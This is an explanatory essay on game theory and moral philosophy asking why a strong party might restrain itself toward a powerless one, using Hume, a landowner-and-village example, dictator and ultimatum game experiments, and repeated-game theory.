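# Why a powerful agent might cooperate with a weak party that has nothing to trade

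## The question, and the ideas from game theory it needs

Most explanations of cooperation depend on the parties' ability to help or harm each other. Merchants keep their bargains because they hope to trade again, and neighbouring states keep the peace partly because war would badly harm them both. These explanations don't apply when one party (the strong party) can take what it wants at little risk, and the other (the weak party) can neither stop it nor offer anything in return. Moral philosophers have long asked whether the strong party then has any reason to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us state the question exactly.

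### Hume's weak creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species living among humans. Its members can reason, but they are so much weaker than we are, in body and mind, that they can never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". What would we owe them?

Hume answers that the laws of humanity would oblige us to give the creatures "gentle usage", but we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. They would have no property rights that we had to respect, and would keep their possessions by our permission. Only our compassion would limit what we did to them.

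Hume uses "justice" narrowly, to mean chiefly the rules about property and promises that let people live together. He thinks people have these rules only because they are useful, and he argues for this by imagining circumstances in which they would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need rules about property. If everyone cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves, nobody would need promises. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will save them, whoever owns it, and Hume doubts that anyone would call this a crime. In the case of the weak creatures, he changes the balance of power. The strong suffer no inconvenience from using their power over the creatures, so a rule against using it would be useless and would not arise.

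The rule would be very useful to the creatures, but Hume doesn't count them because he thinks they and their masters do not form a society, which "supposes a degree of equality". The philosopher Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, objected that rules may still protect people who have no part in making them. For example, the laws that adults agree on can give rights to children, who make no laws. Baier charitably reads Hume as making a more modest claim, that the weak cannot count on rules that the strong made to suit themselves. This is easier to defend than the claim that such rules could never cover the weak, and it leaves open what the weak could count on instead.

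Hume thought the case had real examples. He writes that humans plainly stand in this position toward animals. He also says that European colonists' superiority over native peoples "tempted us to imagine" the same gap, and led them to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that Hume thought the colonists had misjudged the gap, in which case they owed native peoples justice as well as kindness. He does not argue the point, and the economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, finds it difficult to know how he would have defended it. If the colonists abandoned humanity along with justice, then the only restraint Hume leaves on the powerful failed in the gravest case he mentions.

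Hume still considers humanity a serious duty despite that failure. Sugden, working mainly from Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, notes that Hume treats a father's duty to care for his children as a plain moral obligation, and likewise a rich man's duty to share with those in need. English law of the time backed the second duty by requiring parishes to support their destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. On Sugden's reading, justice begins in self-interest, because each person gains when everyone keeps the rules, while humanity begins in sympathy, which needs no gain. So "justice" here stands for a motive to hold back that depends on what the other side can do, and "humanity" for one that does not.

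### A landowner, a stream and a village

Suppose a landowner controls the sluice on a stream, and a village lies below it. Each spring the landowner lets the village's usual share of the water through or keeps all of it for the estate. Keeping it all earns the landowner 10 silver coins that year, and letting the share through earns 8. The villagers have enough to eat if the water comes and go hungry if it doesn't. They eat everything they grow, so they have nothing to pay with, and the estate needs no more workers. Guards stand at the sluice, and all other land within reach belongs to someone else.

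The villagers lack anything to offer, any power to hurt and any way to leave. A party can have one of these without the others, though the word "powerless" blurs the difference. Hume's creatures have something to offer, since they own things that we covet and can obey orders, but they gain nothing from it because their masters can take it without giving anything in return. A band of raiders produces nothing that anyone wants, but its neighbours still treat it with care because it can hurt them. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, whose book Sugden discusses, calls people vulnerable when they cannot add, by their own efforts, to what cooperation produces. This definition includes infants and people with severe disabilities from birth, but it concerns only the first lack, so someone who is vulnerable in this sense may still have a family with the power to hurt.

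Being able to leave can save people who cannot pay or fight, provided they have somewhere to go. It puts pressure on the strong party only if that party loses something when they leave. If the villagers could move to another valley, they would be safe even if the landowner kept the water.

The villagers need two things from the landowner, restraint and aid. Restraint means not taking from the weak party or harming it, even though taking would bring a larger immediate gain. The cost of restraint, written c, is what the strong party gives up in one period by not taking. In this case, restraint means opening the sluice, and c is 2 coins a year. Aid means giving the weak party something at the strong party's own expense, such as sending grain to the village after a hailstorm. Aid is more demanding, so an argument that supports restraint may not support aid. Whether an act counts as restraint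 or aid depends on a baseline, which the strong party often sets. For example, a landowner who regards the stream as private property will describe opening the sluice as aid.

### Payoffs, dominant choices and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff is a number that represents how highly a player ranks an outcome. It can reflect anything the player cares about, not just selfish gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two saints who want nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogota, but the rules of the aid agency that funds them can put them in the same dilemma as two thieves.

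This breadth causes a problem here. Suppose the landowner pities the villagers. If the payoffs include that pity, opening the sluice may simply be the choice with the higher payoff, and the cost of restraint no longer shows. Economists met the same problem in experiments. Capraro (2022) recounts that people in simple games do not always choose what earns them the most money, and that one response was to propose "social preferences", in which a person's utility depends on other people's payoffs as well as their own. That is a sensible model of people, but here we need to see what restraint costs and what outweighs that cost. So c is only the material loss of 2 coins, and care for the villagers is a separate, possible reason to accept that loss.

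One choice strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can get a higher payoff by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess and give evidence against the other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the underlying game at the RAND Corporation, where in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with "you" listed first in each pair, the game looks like this:

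| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You confess | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Confessing gives you 5 instead of 3 if your accomplice stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if your accomplice confesses. Confessing therefore strictly dominates silence, and the same holds for your accomplice. Both of you confess and get 1 each, though you could both have had 3. Mutual confession is the only equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a general form in which staying silent becomes "cooperating" and confessing becomes "defecting". The four payoffs can be any numbers, as long as a lone defector gets the most, followed by joint cooperators, then joint defectors, then a lone cooperator.

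### Why the landowner is in no such dilemma

Writers on cooperation reach for the prisoner's dilemma so readily that it is worth checking whether the landowner and the villagers are in one. Give the villagers a choice, so that the table has two columns. They can protest or keep quiet. The landowner's coins come first, and the villagers get 1 if they eat and 0 if they go hungry. (The two sides use different scales, so nothing follows from comparing a villager's 1 with a landowner's 8.)

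| | Villagers keep quiet | Villagers protest |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner opens the sluice | 8, 1 | 8, 1 |
| Landowner keeps the water | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |

The columns are identical because nothing the villagers do changes what either side gets. Keeping the water dominates opening the sluice, just as confessing dominates silence in the prisoner's dilemma. The difference is that only one player here, the landowner, has a real decision to make.

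The second difference matters more for the weak party. Two prisoners who both confess would both prefer to have stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the dilemma also covers lopsided versions, in which the two players have different payoffs and one may even lack a dominant choice, but in every version it counts as a dilemma, both players rank joint cooperation above joint defection. The landowner does not, because keeping the water leaves the landowner with 10 coins, more than in any other cell of the table. An enforceable contract to cooperate would solve the prisoners' problem, and both would sign it, but the landowner has nothing to gain from such a contract and would decline.

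Adding an exit changes the prisoners' game. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the optional version, each player may also sit out, and if either does, both receive a middling payoff, say 2 on the scale above. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by sitting out for 2 than by staying in for 1. Exit has this effect because each player can gain from dealing with the other. Without that gain, as in the landowner's case, the strong party loses nothing when the weak party leaves.

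The landowner's table may not strictly describe a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word only for situations in which at least one agent must anticipate how others will respond. For example, someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill needs to know its weight and how firmly it sits in the ground, but someone who wants to kick a person down the hill must also consider how the person will respond, unless the person is "unconscious, bound or otherwise incapacitated". Hume's creatures are conscious and resent what happens to them, but the strong party can leave their responses out of its calculations, as it would with the rock. Any self-interested reason to open the sluice has to come from something that the table leaves out.

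### Later rounds

The table describes a one-shot interaction, an encounter whose outcome affects no later dealings between the same parties. When the same parties face the same encounter repeatedly and can respond to what happened earlier, they are in a repeated game. To compare a gain now with a loss later, game theorists use a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. In *Game Theory*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2004) explains that a player multiplies the payoff one period ahead by δ, the payoff two periods ahead by δ², and so on, and adds everything up. With δ at 0.9, a coin next year is worth 0.9 of a coin today, and a coin in ten years is worth about 0.35. A payment of c in every period, starting now and never ending, is worth c/(1 − δ) today. Opening the sluice every spring forever therefore costs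 the landowner 2/0.1, or 20 coins in today's terms.

*Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives two mathematically equivalent readings of the discount factor δ. A player may be impatient and care less about later periods, or may care about every period equally while the game has a chance of 1 − δ of ending after each round. The second reading matters more when power is very unequal, because the strong party may be able to decide whether there is a next round. The discount factor alone does not determine whether repetition protects the weak party.

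### Where a reason for restraint could come from

The landowner will lose 2 coins this spring by opening the sluice. The possible reasons to open it anyway are of four kinds, grouped by whose response they depend on.

- The villagers themselves may respond, this year or later. They might pay, retaliate or leave. The example rules all of this out as it stands, but real cases seldom come so clean, and a party that looks as if it has nothing may turn out to have something.
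- Other people may respond on the villagers' behalf, or simply because of what they have learned about the landowner. A neighbour may refuse to lend to someone who starves villages, or a court may impose a fine. The strong may also fail to hold together. Hume remarks that men, when united, have the force to keep women in subjection everywhere, and that women commonly break up this "confederacy" by winning some of the men over.
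- The landowner may be unsure about either of these. Perhaps the villagers have a powerful cousin, or the passing traveller is a magistrate. A small chance of a heavy penalty can outweigh 2 certain coins, and whether it does depends on the size of the chance and of the penalty.
- Some reasons need no response from anybody. The landowner may care whether the villagers eat, which is Hume's humanity. Or the landowner may think that other strong parties reason in much the same way, so that choosing to spare the weak is evidence about how a still stronger party will choose when the landowner is the weak one. Decision theorists speak here of correlated decisions: choices by separate agents that tend to match because the agents reason alike, without one causing the other.

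Hume's stipulation that the strong suffer no inconvenience at all rules out the first three kinds and leaves only the last. To rely on that stipulation, a landowner would have to know that no neighbour, court or stranger will ever care what happened at the sluice.

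## One-shot interactions: what theory predicts and what people do

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible whenever he turns it on his finger. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. (The story is known as the ring of Gyges, though in Plato's text the shepherd is an ancestor of Gyges, a king of Lydia.) Glaucon claims that a just person with such a ring would soon behave like an unjust one, because people refrain from taking what they want only when they can't get away with it. Socrates eventually replies that injustice harms the soul of whoever commits it, even if no one finds out.

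That reply concerns whether the shepherd has a reason to hold back. Glaucon's claim is about what people would do, and economists have tested a mild version of it since the 1980s. They give someone money, control over a stranger's share of it, and little reason to fear being found out.

### What makes an encounter one-shot

One-shot encounters have no effect on the parties' later dealings, but the parties may know each other's names and other people may be watching.

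An encounter can be anonymous without being one-shot. Two traders who use false names can still meet every week under those names, and each can punish the other for cheating. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, point out that anonymity has two separate effects in experiments. It stops outsiders from responding to what a player did, and it stops partners from recognising each other if they meet again, but only the second effect makes an encounter one-shot.

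An encounter is unobserved if nobody outside it sees what happens. If the villagers below the sluice are about to emigrate for good, the landowner's last dealings with them are one-shot, but the whole valley may be watching. A couple who quarrel in private are unobserved, but they will deal with each other again.

When both sides know that a round is the last in a series, it resembles a one-shot interaction because no rounds follow, but the players still have a history. A generous player may be repaying an earlier kindness, and a harsh one may be settling a score, so their behavior doesn't show how they would treat a stranger.

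The ring protects the shepherd from all of this because nobody knows what he did, so neither his victims nor anyone else can respond. If he cares only about his own gain, theory predicts that he will take everything, which is his dominant choice. Payoffs need not be selfish, so when people in an experiment leave money they could have taken, that is evidence against the assumption that they want only money, not against the mathematics.

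### The dictator game

The standard test is the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum such as $10 and lets the dictator pass any part of it to another participant, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps it all.

Most people don't keep everything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) reports that 64 percent of Engel's dictators gave something, and that the average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 28.3 percent of the money. Those who gave something therefore gave more than 40 percent on average. On these numbers, Glaucon is right about the little over a third who gave nothing.

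In an ordinary experiment, though, the experimenter can see who gave what, so a dictator may want to look decent even though the experimenter won't punish a mean one. Double-blind procedures remove this motive by preventing anyone, including the experimenter, from linking a gift to a person. They cut giving by about half, according to *Preferences over Income Distributions*, a survey of such experiments (Engelmann and Strobel, 2007).

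The most extreme result in that survey comes from Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, who made dictators earn the money first by answering quiz questions. Participants received $10 or $40 depending on how well they did, then divided the money under double-blind conditions. Among the low earners, 92 percent gave nothing, as did 97 percent of the high earners. Nobody gave more than a fifth.

This is very nearly what Glaucon predicted, and the landowner's case is uncomfortably similar. Powerful people tend to believe they earned their position. A landowner who sees the estate as a reward for hard work, and who expects no one to hear about the village, is more like the quiz winners than the students who received $10 for turning up.

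The quiz winners may not show what people are really like, however, because secrecy may also make dictators doubt that there is a recipient at all. Engelmann and Strobel note that dictators may find it strange for experimenters to pay somebody for doing nothing. Dictators give much more when the recipient seems more real. Bohnet and Frey let dictators identify their recipients and let the recipients say something about themselves, while the recipients still could not identify the dictators. The average gift rose to 52 percent, and about 40 percent of dictators gave away more than half. In an experiment by Charness and Gneezy, just revealing family names raised the average from 18 to 27 percent.

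The recipients were equally powerless in all of these experiments, but the average share they received ranged from almost nothing to more than half, depending on whether the dictator had earned the money, who could see the choice and how vividly the recipient came across as a person. Much seems to depend on whether the strong party pays attention to the weak one, which the weak one can't force it to do.

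### Giving and taking

The dictator game measures aid, but restraint is the more basic issue at the sluice. Researchers have studied restraint in two ways, and the results seem at first to conflict.

One way to test whether gifts in the dictator game simply reflect how much dictators care about the recipient's money is to add a "take option". The dictator can give up to $10 as before, but can also take a little, say $3, of the recipient's own money. Anyone who would have given $2 can still do so, so if that explanation were right, the extra option shouldn't change what the givers do. Engel found no statistically significant effect of the option. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the same data and confirmed most of Engel's results, but found that the take option reduces giving substantially.

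An experiment by Bardsley (2008), which Engelmann and Strobel describe, suggests why. Dictators started with £10 and recipients with £5. In one version the dictators could only give, and in the other they could only take, up to £3. About 45 percent made the most selfish choice in each version. So about 55 percent gave something in the giving version, but only about 15 percent took nothing in the taking version. One would expect at least 55 percent to take nothing, since someone willing to give money to a poorer stranger should not take money from one.

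Engelmann and Strobel think the people in the middle were compromising between keeping money and being fair, and judged fairness by the choices available to them. Handing over a pound looks decent if the worst you can do is keep everything, but so does taking one pound if you could have taken three. This is bad for the weak because a strong party's options usually include some terrible ones, so a conqueror who could have enslaved a village may feel merciful for taking half its harvest.

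Researchers also study restraint with the Taking Game, in which the recipient starts with the entire sum and the dictator decides how much to take. Flage pooled 39 experiments, covering 7,262 decisions. Dictators left recipients about 35.5 percent of the money in the Taking Game and about 27.5 percent in the ordinary dictator game. The possible outcomes are the same in both games, so the 8-point difference comes from who held the money at the start.

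Individual experiments on this point disagree. Many find no significant difference, and a few find that recipients do worse when dictators take. The pooled effect is modest (0.26 standard deviations), but there are good reasons to believe in it, since people tend to think taking something is worse than failing to give it, and taking also disturbs the status quo. Flage cites an experiment by Korenok, Millner and Razzolini in which a large majority of dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with the same payoffs, and gave up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking. Dictators also took less from recipients who had earned the money.

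These results are consistent if we separate the dictator's options from the dictator's beliefs about what the recipient owns. Adding a worse option makes mildly bad ones look better, while placing the money in the recipient's hands makes taking any of it look like theft. Hume denied his weak creatures any right to property, and the Taking Game gives a rough idea of how much they would lose as a result. A landowner who thinks the stream belongs to the village has to take the water from the villagers, while one who thinks it is part of the estate only has to refuse to share it.

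This protection is still weak. The average dictator took nearly two-thirds of money that belonged to someone else. Dictators were also more generous when the payoffs were hypothetical, which is a reason to be cautious about what people say they would do with power over others.

### Weak recipients and powerless ones

The recipient in a dictator game has no power, but the responder in an ultimatum game can reject the proposer's suggested division, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts anything above zero, so a proposer who knows this offers next to nothing. In practice, proposers offer around 40 percent on average, and responders often reject small offers. Proposers presumably offer more than the 28 percent typical of dictator games partly because the responder can reject the offer.

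There are intermediate cases between these games. Suppose a rejection multiplies both shares by a fraction *f* instead of destroying them. When *f* is 0, this is the ordinary ultimatum game. When *f* is 0.9, a responder who rejects a split of 70 to 30 turns it into 63 to 27, so the proposer loses 7 and the responder loses 3. When *f* is 1, rejection changes nothing and the responder is powerless. If generosity were a response to threats, we would expect offers to fall steadily as *f* rises and to be lowest when *f* is 1.

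In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) used a modified ultimatum game to shift power toward the person making the offer. Offers fell as the recipient grew weaker, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all.

Their explanation is that total powerlessness changes how the allocator sees the situation. An allocator treats a recipient with a little power as a weak opponent in a bargain, and so offers less. When the recipient has no power, the allocator stops seeing them as an opponent and starts to feel responsible for what happens to them. Recipients expected to do better with more power and especially wanted to avoid having none, even though having none brought them higher offers than having a little.

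If the finding holds generally, it would favor the villagers, who have nothing to bargain with. But it would also mean that a small, ineffective threat could harm them by leading the landowner to oppose them instead of protecting them. Two other experiments make the finding hard to rely on.

Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, had students at ETH Zürich bargain over work instead of money. Each pair had to divide 300 simple sums, and if the responder rejected the proposal, the pair had to do 600. In the version with a weak responder, rejection gave the responder 60 more sums and the proposer 240 more. In the version with a weak proposer, it gave the responder 30 fewer and the proposer 330 more. In a third, balanced version, the less work a proposer offered to do, the more the proposer had to do after a rejection. The experiment ran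 online and was double-blind, because openly giving people power over others might evoke social norms against abusing it.

Ninety-eight pairs of students finished the experiment. The division of work changed with the balance of power, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.07). Ciampaglia and colleagues separately measured how much participants cared about others by their donations to the Red Cross, which didn't change with the balance of power. Power seems to have affected how people bargained but not how kind they were in general.

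This doesn't contradict Handgraaf's finding, because no responder here was powerless: even the weak one could impose 240 extra sums on the proposer. If anything, the steady donations to the Red Cross support the idea that offers rise because of how the allocator sees this particular recipient, since a general increase in kindness should have raised donations too. The donations don't show whether allocators would still feel responsible under the secrecy of a double-blind experiment.

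Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*. They put 256 students in Finland into groups of four, each with one proposer and three responders. In each round, the proposer divided 100 points and had to give each responder at least 10. The responders could then contribute points to a common pot, and the more they contributed, the likelier the proposer was to lose that round's points. They never got their contributions back, so each had a reason to let the others contribute instead. The researchers varied how large a pot the responders needed to succeed, and in one condition the responders couldn't act at all.

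| Acting together was | Proposer kept | Each responder got | Fair amount for a proposer to keep, according to proposers | The same, according to responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Medium | 37 | 21 | 30 | 36 |
| Hard | 48 | 17 | 38 | 34 |
| Impossible | 49 | 17 | 45 | 32 |

Proposers shared more when the responders could easily act together, and they did so from the start, before responders had punished anyone. The bottom row shows no sign that proposers became generous again when responders were helpless. They kept about as much as proposers who faced responders with a faint chance of success.

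The last two columns come from a questionnaire after the game. When resistance was easy, proposers and responders agreed that the proposer could fairly keep about 30 points. When it was impossible, responders gave a similar figure, but proposers said 45. It looks as though powerful proposers adjusted their idea of fairness to what they could get, although people may also have chosen their answers to justify what they had already done.

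Several differences between the experiments may explain why the powerless did relatively well in only one of them. The groups in Finland stayed together for 20 rounds, so this was not a one-shot game, though repetition is of little use to responders who can't do anything in any round. Having three responders may also matter, since it is easier to feel responsible for one person than for a group. The guaranteed 10 points may have made it easier to take the rest. Gordon and Puurtinen didn't set out to test any of these explanations. It is reasonable to believe that powerlessness can sometimes bring out a sense of responsibility in the stronger party, but a weak party can't reasonably count on it.

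Even so, proposers in the bottom row could have kept 70 points with no risk and kept 49. Self-interest doesn't explain the other 21.

### Did evolution make people too generous for one-shot encounters?

Perhaps people give to strangers because, for most of human history, it was hard to be sure of never meeting a stranger again. Delton and colleagues start from the observation that nobody can know for certain that an encounter is one-shot while both parties are alive. Wasting one kindness is usually a far smaller loss than the years of cooperation you may miss by treating a future partner as a passing stranger. A good rule of thumb therefore leans toward kindness even when another meeting seems very unlikely.

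Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, give the example of tipping a waiter in a country you don't plan to revisit. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in the letter *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains...*, describe a traveller who refuses to share a taxi with a man at the airport and discovers the next day that the man is running the traveller's job interview.

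To see how strong the effect can be, suppose two people can help each other, and each act of help takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 3. Nine encounters in ten are one-shot. The rest begin relationships that last ten rounds on average, with a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. Your partner plays tit for tat, helping first and then copying whatever you did in the previous round.

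If you help as well, you get 3 − 1 = 2 each round. On average you get 2 from a one-shot encounter and 20 from a relationship, so the expected value of helping is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. If you never help, you get 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so helping is better even though the stranger will probably never come back.

More generally, write *c* for the cost of helping, *b* for its benefit to the other party, *p* for the chance that the encounter is one-shot and δ for the chance of another round in a relationship. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, gives the condition under which a population of tit-for-tat players can resist people who never help:

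c/b < δ(1 − p) / (1 − δp)

In the example, when players can't tell at all which kind of encounter they are in, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.47.

Delton and colleagues also simulated agents who had an unreliable clue about whether they would meet their partner again. Each generation had 500 agents, paired at random. In one set of simulations, the researchers had agents interpret the clue as well as possible and let their willingness to help someone they believed they would never see again evolve. In another, they had agents always act on their beliefs and let the amount of evidence needed to convince them that an encounter was one-shot evolve. Successful agents left more offspring, and each run lasted 10,000 generations. No third party could reward or punish anyone, so reputation played no part. Under most of the conditions they tried, agents evolved to help partners they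 would never see again.

However, the simulated agents had only two strategies, and Zefferman thinks this produced the result. An agent that refused to help in the first round had to keep refusing, whereas real people can apologise. Zefferman therefore added a strategy that refuses in the first round and helps in any later rounds.

In the example above, the latecomer playing against a tit-for-tat partner gains 3 in the first round, loses 1 in the second while the partner retaliates, and then gets 2 a round like everyone else. The expected value is about 4.5, compared with 3.8 from helping at once. Mistaking a partner for a stranger does less harm when the player can make up for it afterwards, so there is less reason to be nice to everybody just in case.

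Zefferman tested 250 combinations of costs, benefits and probabilities to see how many allow helping a new partner to persist when players have no information about the future. It persists in 237 combinations with the original two strategies, but in only 160 when some players refuse at first and help later. It persists in none when those players also stop helping for good after a partner refuses, and a more forgiving version of tit for tat is included. Zefferman concludes that repeated dealings can support many patterns of behaviour, both kind and unkind, and that people evolved to learn the norms of the group they grew up in.

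Delton and Krasnow reply that their model predicts this. In the simulations where helping disappears, the best opening move is to refuse to help, even for a player who is certain that the relationship will be long. A player then loses nothing by mistaking a long-term partner for a stranger, so the argument that such mistakes are harmful does not apply. Delton and Krasnow had assumed that people already tended to cooperate in long relationships and asked what uncertainty adds to that tendency.

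That seems right as an account of the mathematics, but some kindness to strangers follows only if our ancestors' long relationships usually rewarded kindness from the first meeting rather than a cautious start. Simulations can't establish which they rewarded, and Delton and Krasnow agree that the answer has to come from ethnographic and psychological evidence.

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, point out that the simulated agents can't change course when they learn more about how long a relationship will last. Once they can, kindness to strangers no longer evolves reliably. Zimmermann and Efferson also show that the evolved behaviour is what an unbiased rational player would choose under the same uncertainty, so we don't need to assume that evolution gave people a special bias. According to the abstract of *Super-additive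 cooperation*, repeated dealings alone don't reliably support cooperation when players can choose how much to help, as they can in the dictator game, instead of only helping or refusing.

So the theory plausibly explains some human generosity if its conditions held, which is uncertain. Differences between societies give the norm theory some support. For instance, Flage finds that participants in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, left more for recipients in Taking Games. Both theories could be true, since a person could inherit a mild readiness to help and learn from others when to act on it.

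Neither theory gives the landowner a new reason to open the sluice. They explain where a motive to help might come from, but explaining the motive won't create it in a landowner who lacks it. The theory of costly mistakes also concerns partners who can help each other, because the loss from turning away a future partner is the help that partner would have given. If the 3 that you receive from your partner in the example is changed to 0, you lose 1 in every round you help and get nothing back, however long the relationship lasts.

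If evolution did produce kindness in this way, then kindness toward the helpless is a side effect of a habit formed among people who could return favours. The side effect may be robust, because people often give without calculating first. But the proposers in Finland noticed at once what their responders could do to them, which suggests that people do keep track of power. And a strong party that had never depended on partners would have had no occasion to form the habit.

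## The shadow of the future, and why it needs a partner who can respond

An agent with no kindness may still treat a partner well if the two are going to meet again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized the term "the shadow of the future" for this effect of later dealings on present behavior. Around 1980 he ran computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. Tit for tat, a simple program, did better than far more elaborate ones.

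Those programs were equals because each could hurt any other by refusing to cooperate. The villagers below the sluice have no such power, and we can calculate exactly what difference that makes.

### How equals keep each other honest

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and repeat it with no fixed end. Suppose both players follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A player who defects gets 5 at once but only 1 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again. That is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

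3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ and this becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Game theorists write T for the temptation of defecting alone (5 here), R for the reward of joint cooperation (3) and P for the punishment of joint defection (1). The general condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Two selfish players can therefore keep cooperating if each values the next round's payoff at least half as much as this round's. The threat to defect forever is credible because a player who expects the partner to carry it out does best by defecting as well. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that no player gains by departing from the plan at any point, even after someone has defected.

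Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat lets cooperation resume, but its milder punishment deters less. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then makes peace gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, so δ must be at least two-thirds to deter this. Neither strategy guarantees cooperation. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither can do better than defect, however patient they are.

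### The folk theorem

These strategies illustrate a much more general result, called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any average payoffs that the game makes possible, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma that lowest payoff is 1, since a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. Joint cooperation gives each player 3, so the threat of being held to 1 can sustain it.

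*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests cooperation in language models, proves a version that is easier to apply. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, repeated play can sustain that outcome in equilibrium when the chance of another round is high enough.

No such outcome exists for the landowner, who already does best by keeping the water. The villagers can't push the landowner below those 10 coins, which are also the most the landowner can get. The folk theorem still holds, but the only behaviour it supports is keeping the water every year.

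### How much the weak party has to be able to do

Now the villagers can punish the landowner for keeping the water. In each later year they can impose a loss of L coins, perhaps by breaking the estate's fences at night. We assume that this costs them nothing, so the landowner believes they will do it.

A landowner who keeps the water every year gains c each year, starting now, and loses L each year, starting next year. In today's terms the gain is c/(1 − δ) and the loss is δL/(1 − δ). The two have the same denominator, so it drops out, and restraint pays only if

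δL ≥ c

The condition for the prisoner's dilemma is a special case. There, c is T − R, the amount a player gives up by not defecting on a cooperator, and L is T − P, the amount a defector loses once the partner stops cooperating. L can therefore be a benefit the weak party withholds as well as damage it does.

With c at 2 coins and δ at 0.9, the landowner's choice looks like this:

| Loss the villagers can cause in each later year (L) | Value of always opening the sluice | Value of always keeping the water | Restraint pays if δ is at least |
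|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 55 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 80 | 91 | no δ is high enough |
| 0 | 80 | 100 | no δ is high enough |

If the villagers can cost the landowner 5 coins a year, even a fairly impatient landowner will open the sluice. If they can cost the landowner only 1 coin a year, the landowner will keep the water, however patient, because δ is always below 1 and so δL is always below c. Greater patience makes things worse for the villagers in this row of the table, since raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the advantage of keeping the water from 11 coins to 101.

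In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, some level of patience is always enough to sustain cooperation, because both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, meaning L is greater than c. People who appeal to the shadow of the future when the parties are very unequal often assume, without noticing, that both parties have this preference.

Villagers who can do only a little damage might still get some water. They could accept the stream one spring in three and break fences only if the landowner goes back on that arrangement. It would cost the landowner about two-thirds of a coin a year on average, less than the 1 coin of damage, and a landowner with δ at 0.9 would keep to it. A party with a little power to hurt can thus get a little restraint, but it may not be enough to live on.

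When L is zero, repetition gives the landowner no added reason not to take the water. The landowner faces the same choice every spring, and even after forty years, the villagers' response to the last choice makes no difference to the next.

The inequality is the same whoever imposes the loss, so punishment by outsiders on the villagers' behalf would work equally well. But the inequality assumes that the villagers keep their power to hurt the landowner. If the landowner could remove that power for good, the landowner's patience might work against the villagers.

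### Known and unknown endings

So far nobody has known which round would be the last. Suppose instead that two equals know they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing they do in the tenth can affect a later one, so both defect. Since both will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect from the start, however patient they are. Game theorists call this backward induction.

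In theory, a nearby deadline therefore leads strong agents to treat their partners as powerless from the start. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) argued that cooperation survived in Axelrod's best-known simulation only because the available strategies were restricted. In new simulations that kept the finite game's equilibrium structure, cooperation sometimes flourished for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited it and wiped it out.

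The argument holds only if each player is certain how many rounds there will be and certain that the other is too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this shared knowledge makes cooperation possible again.

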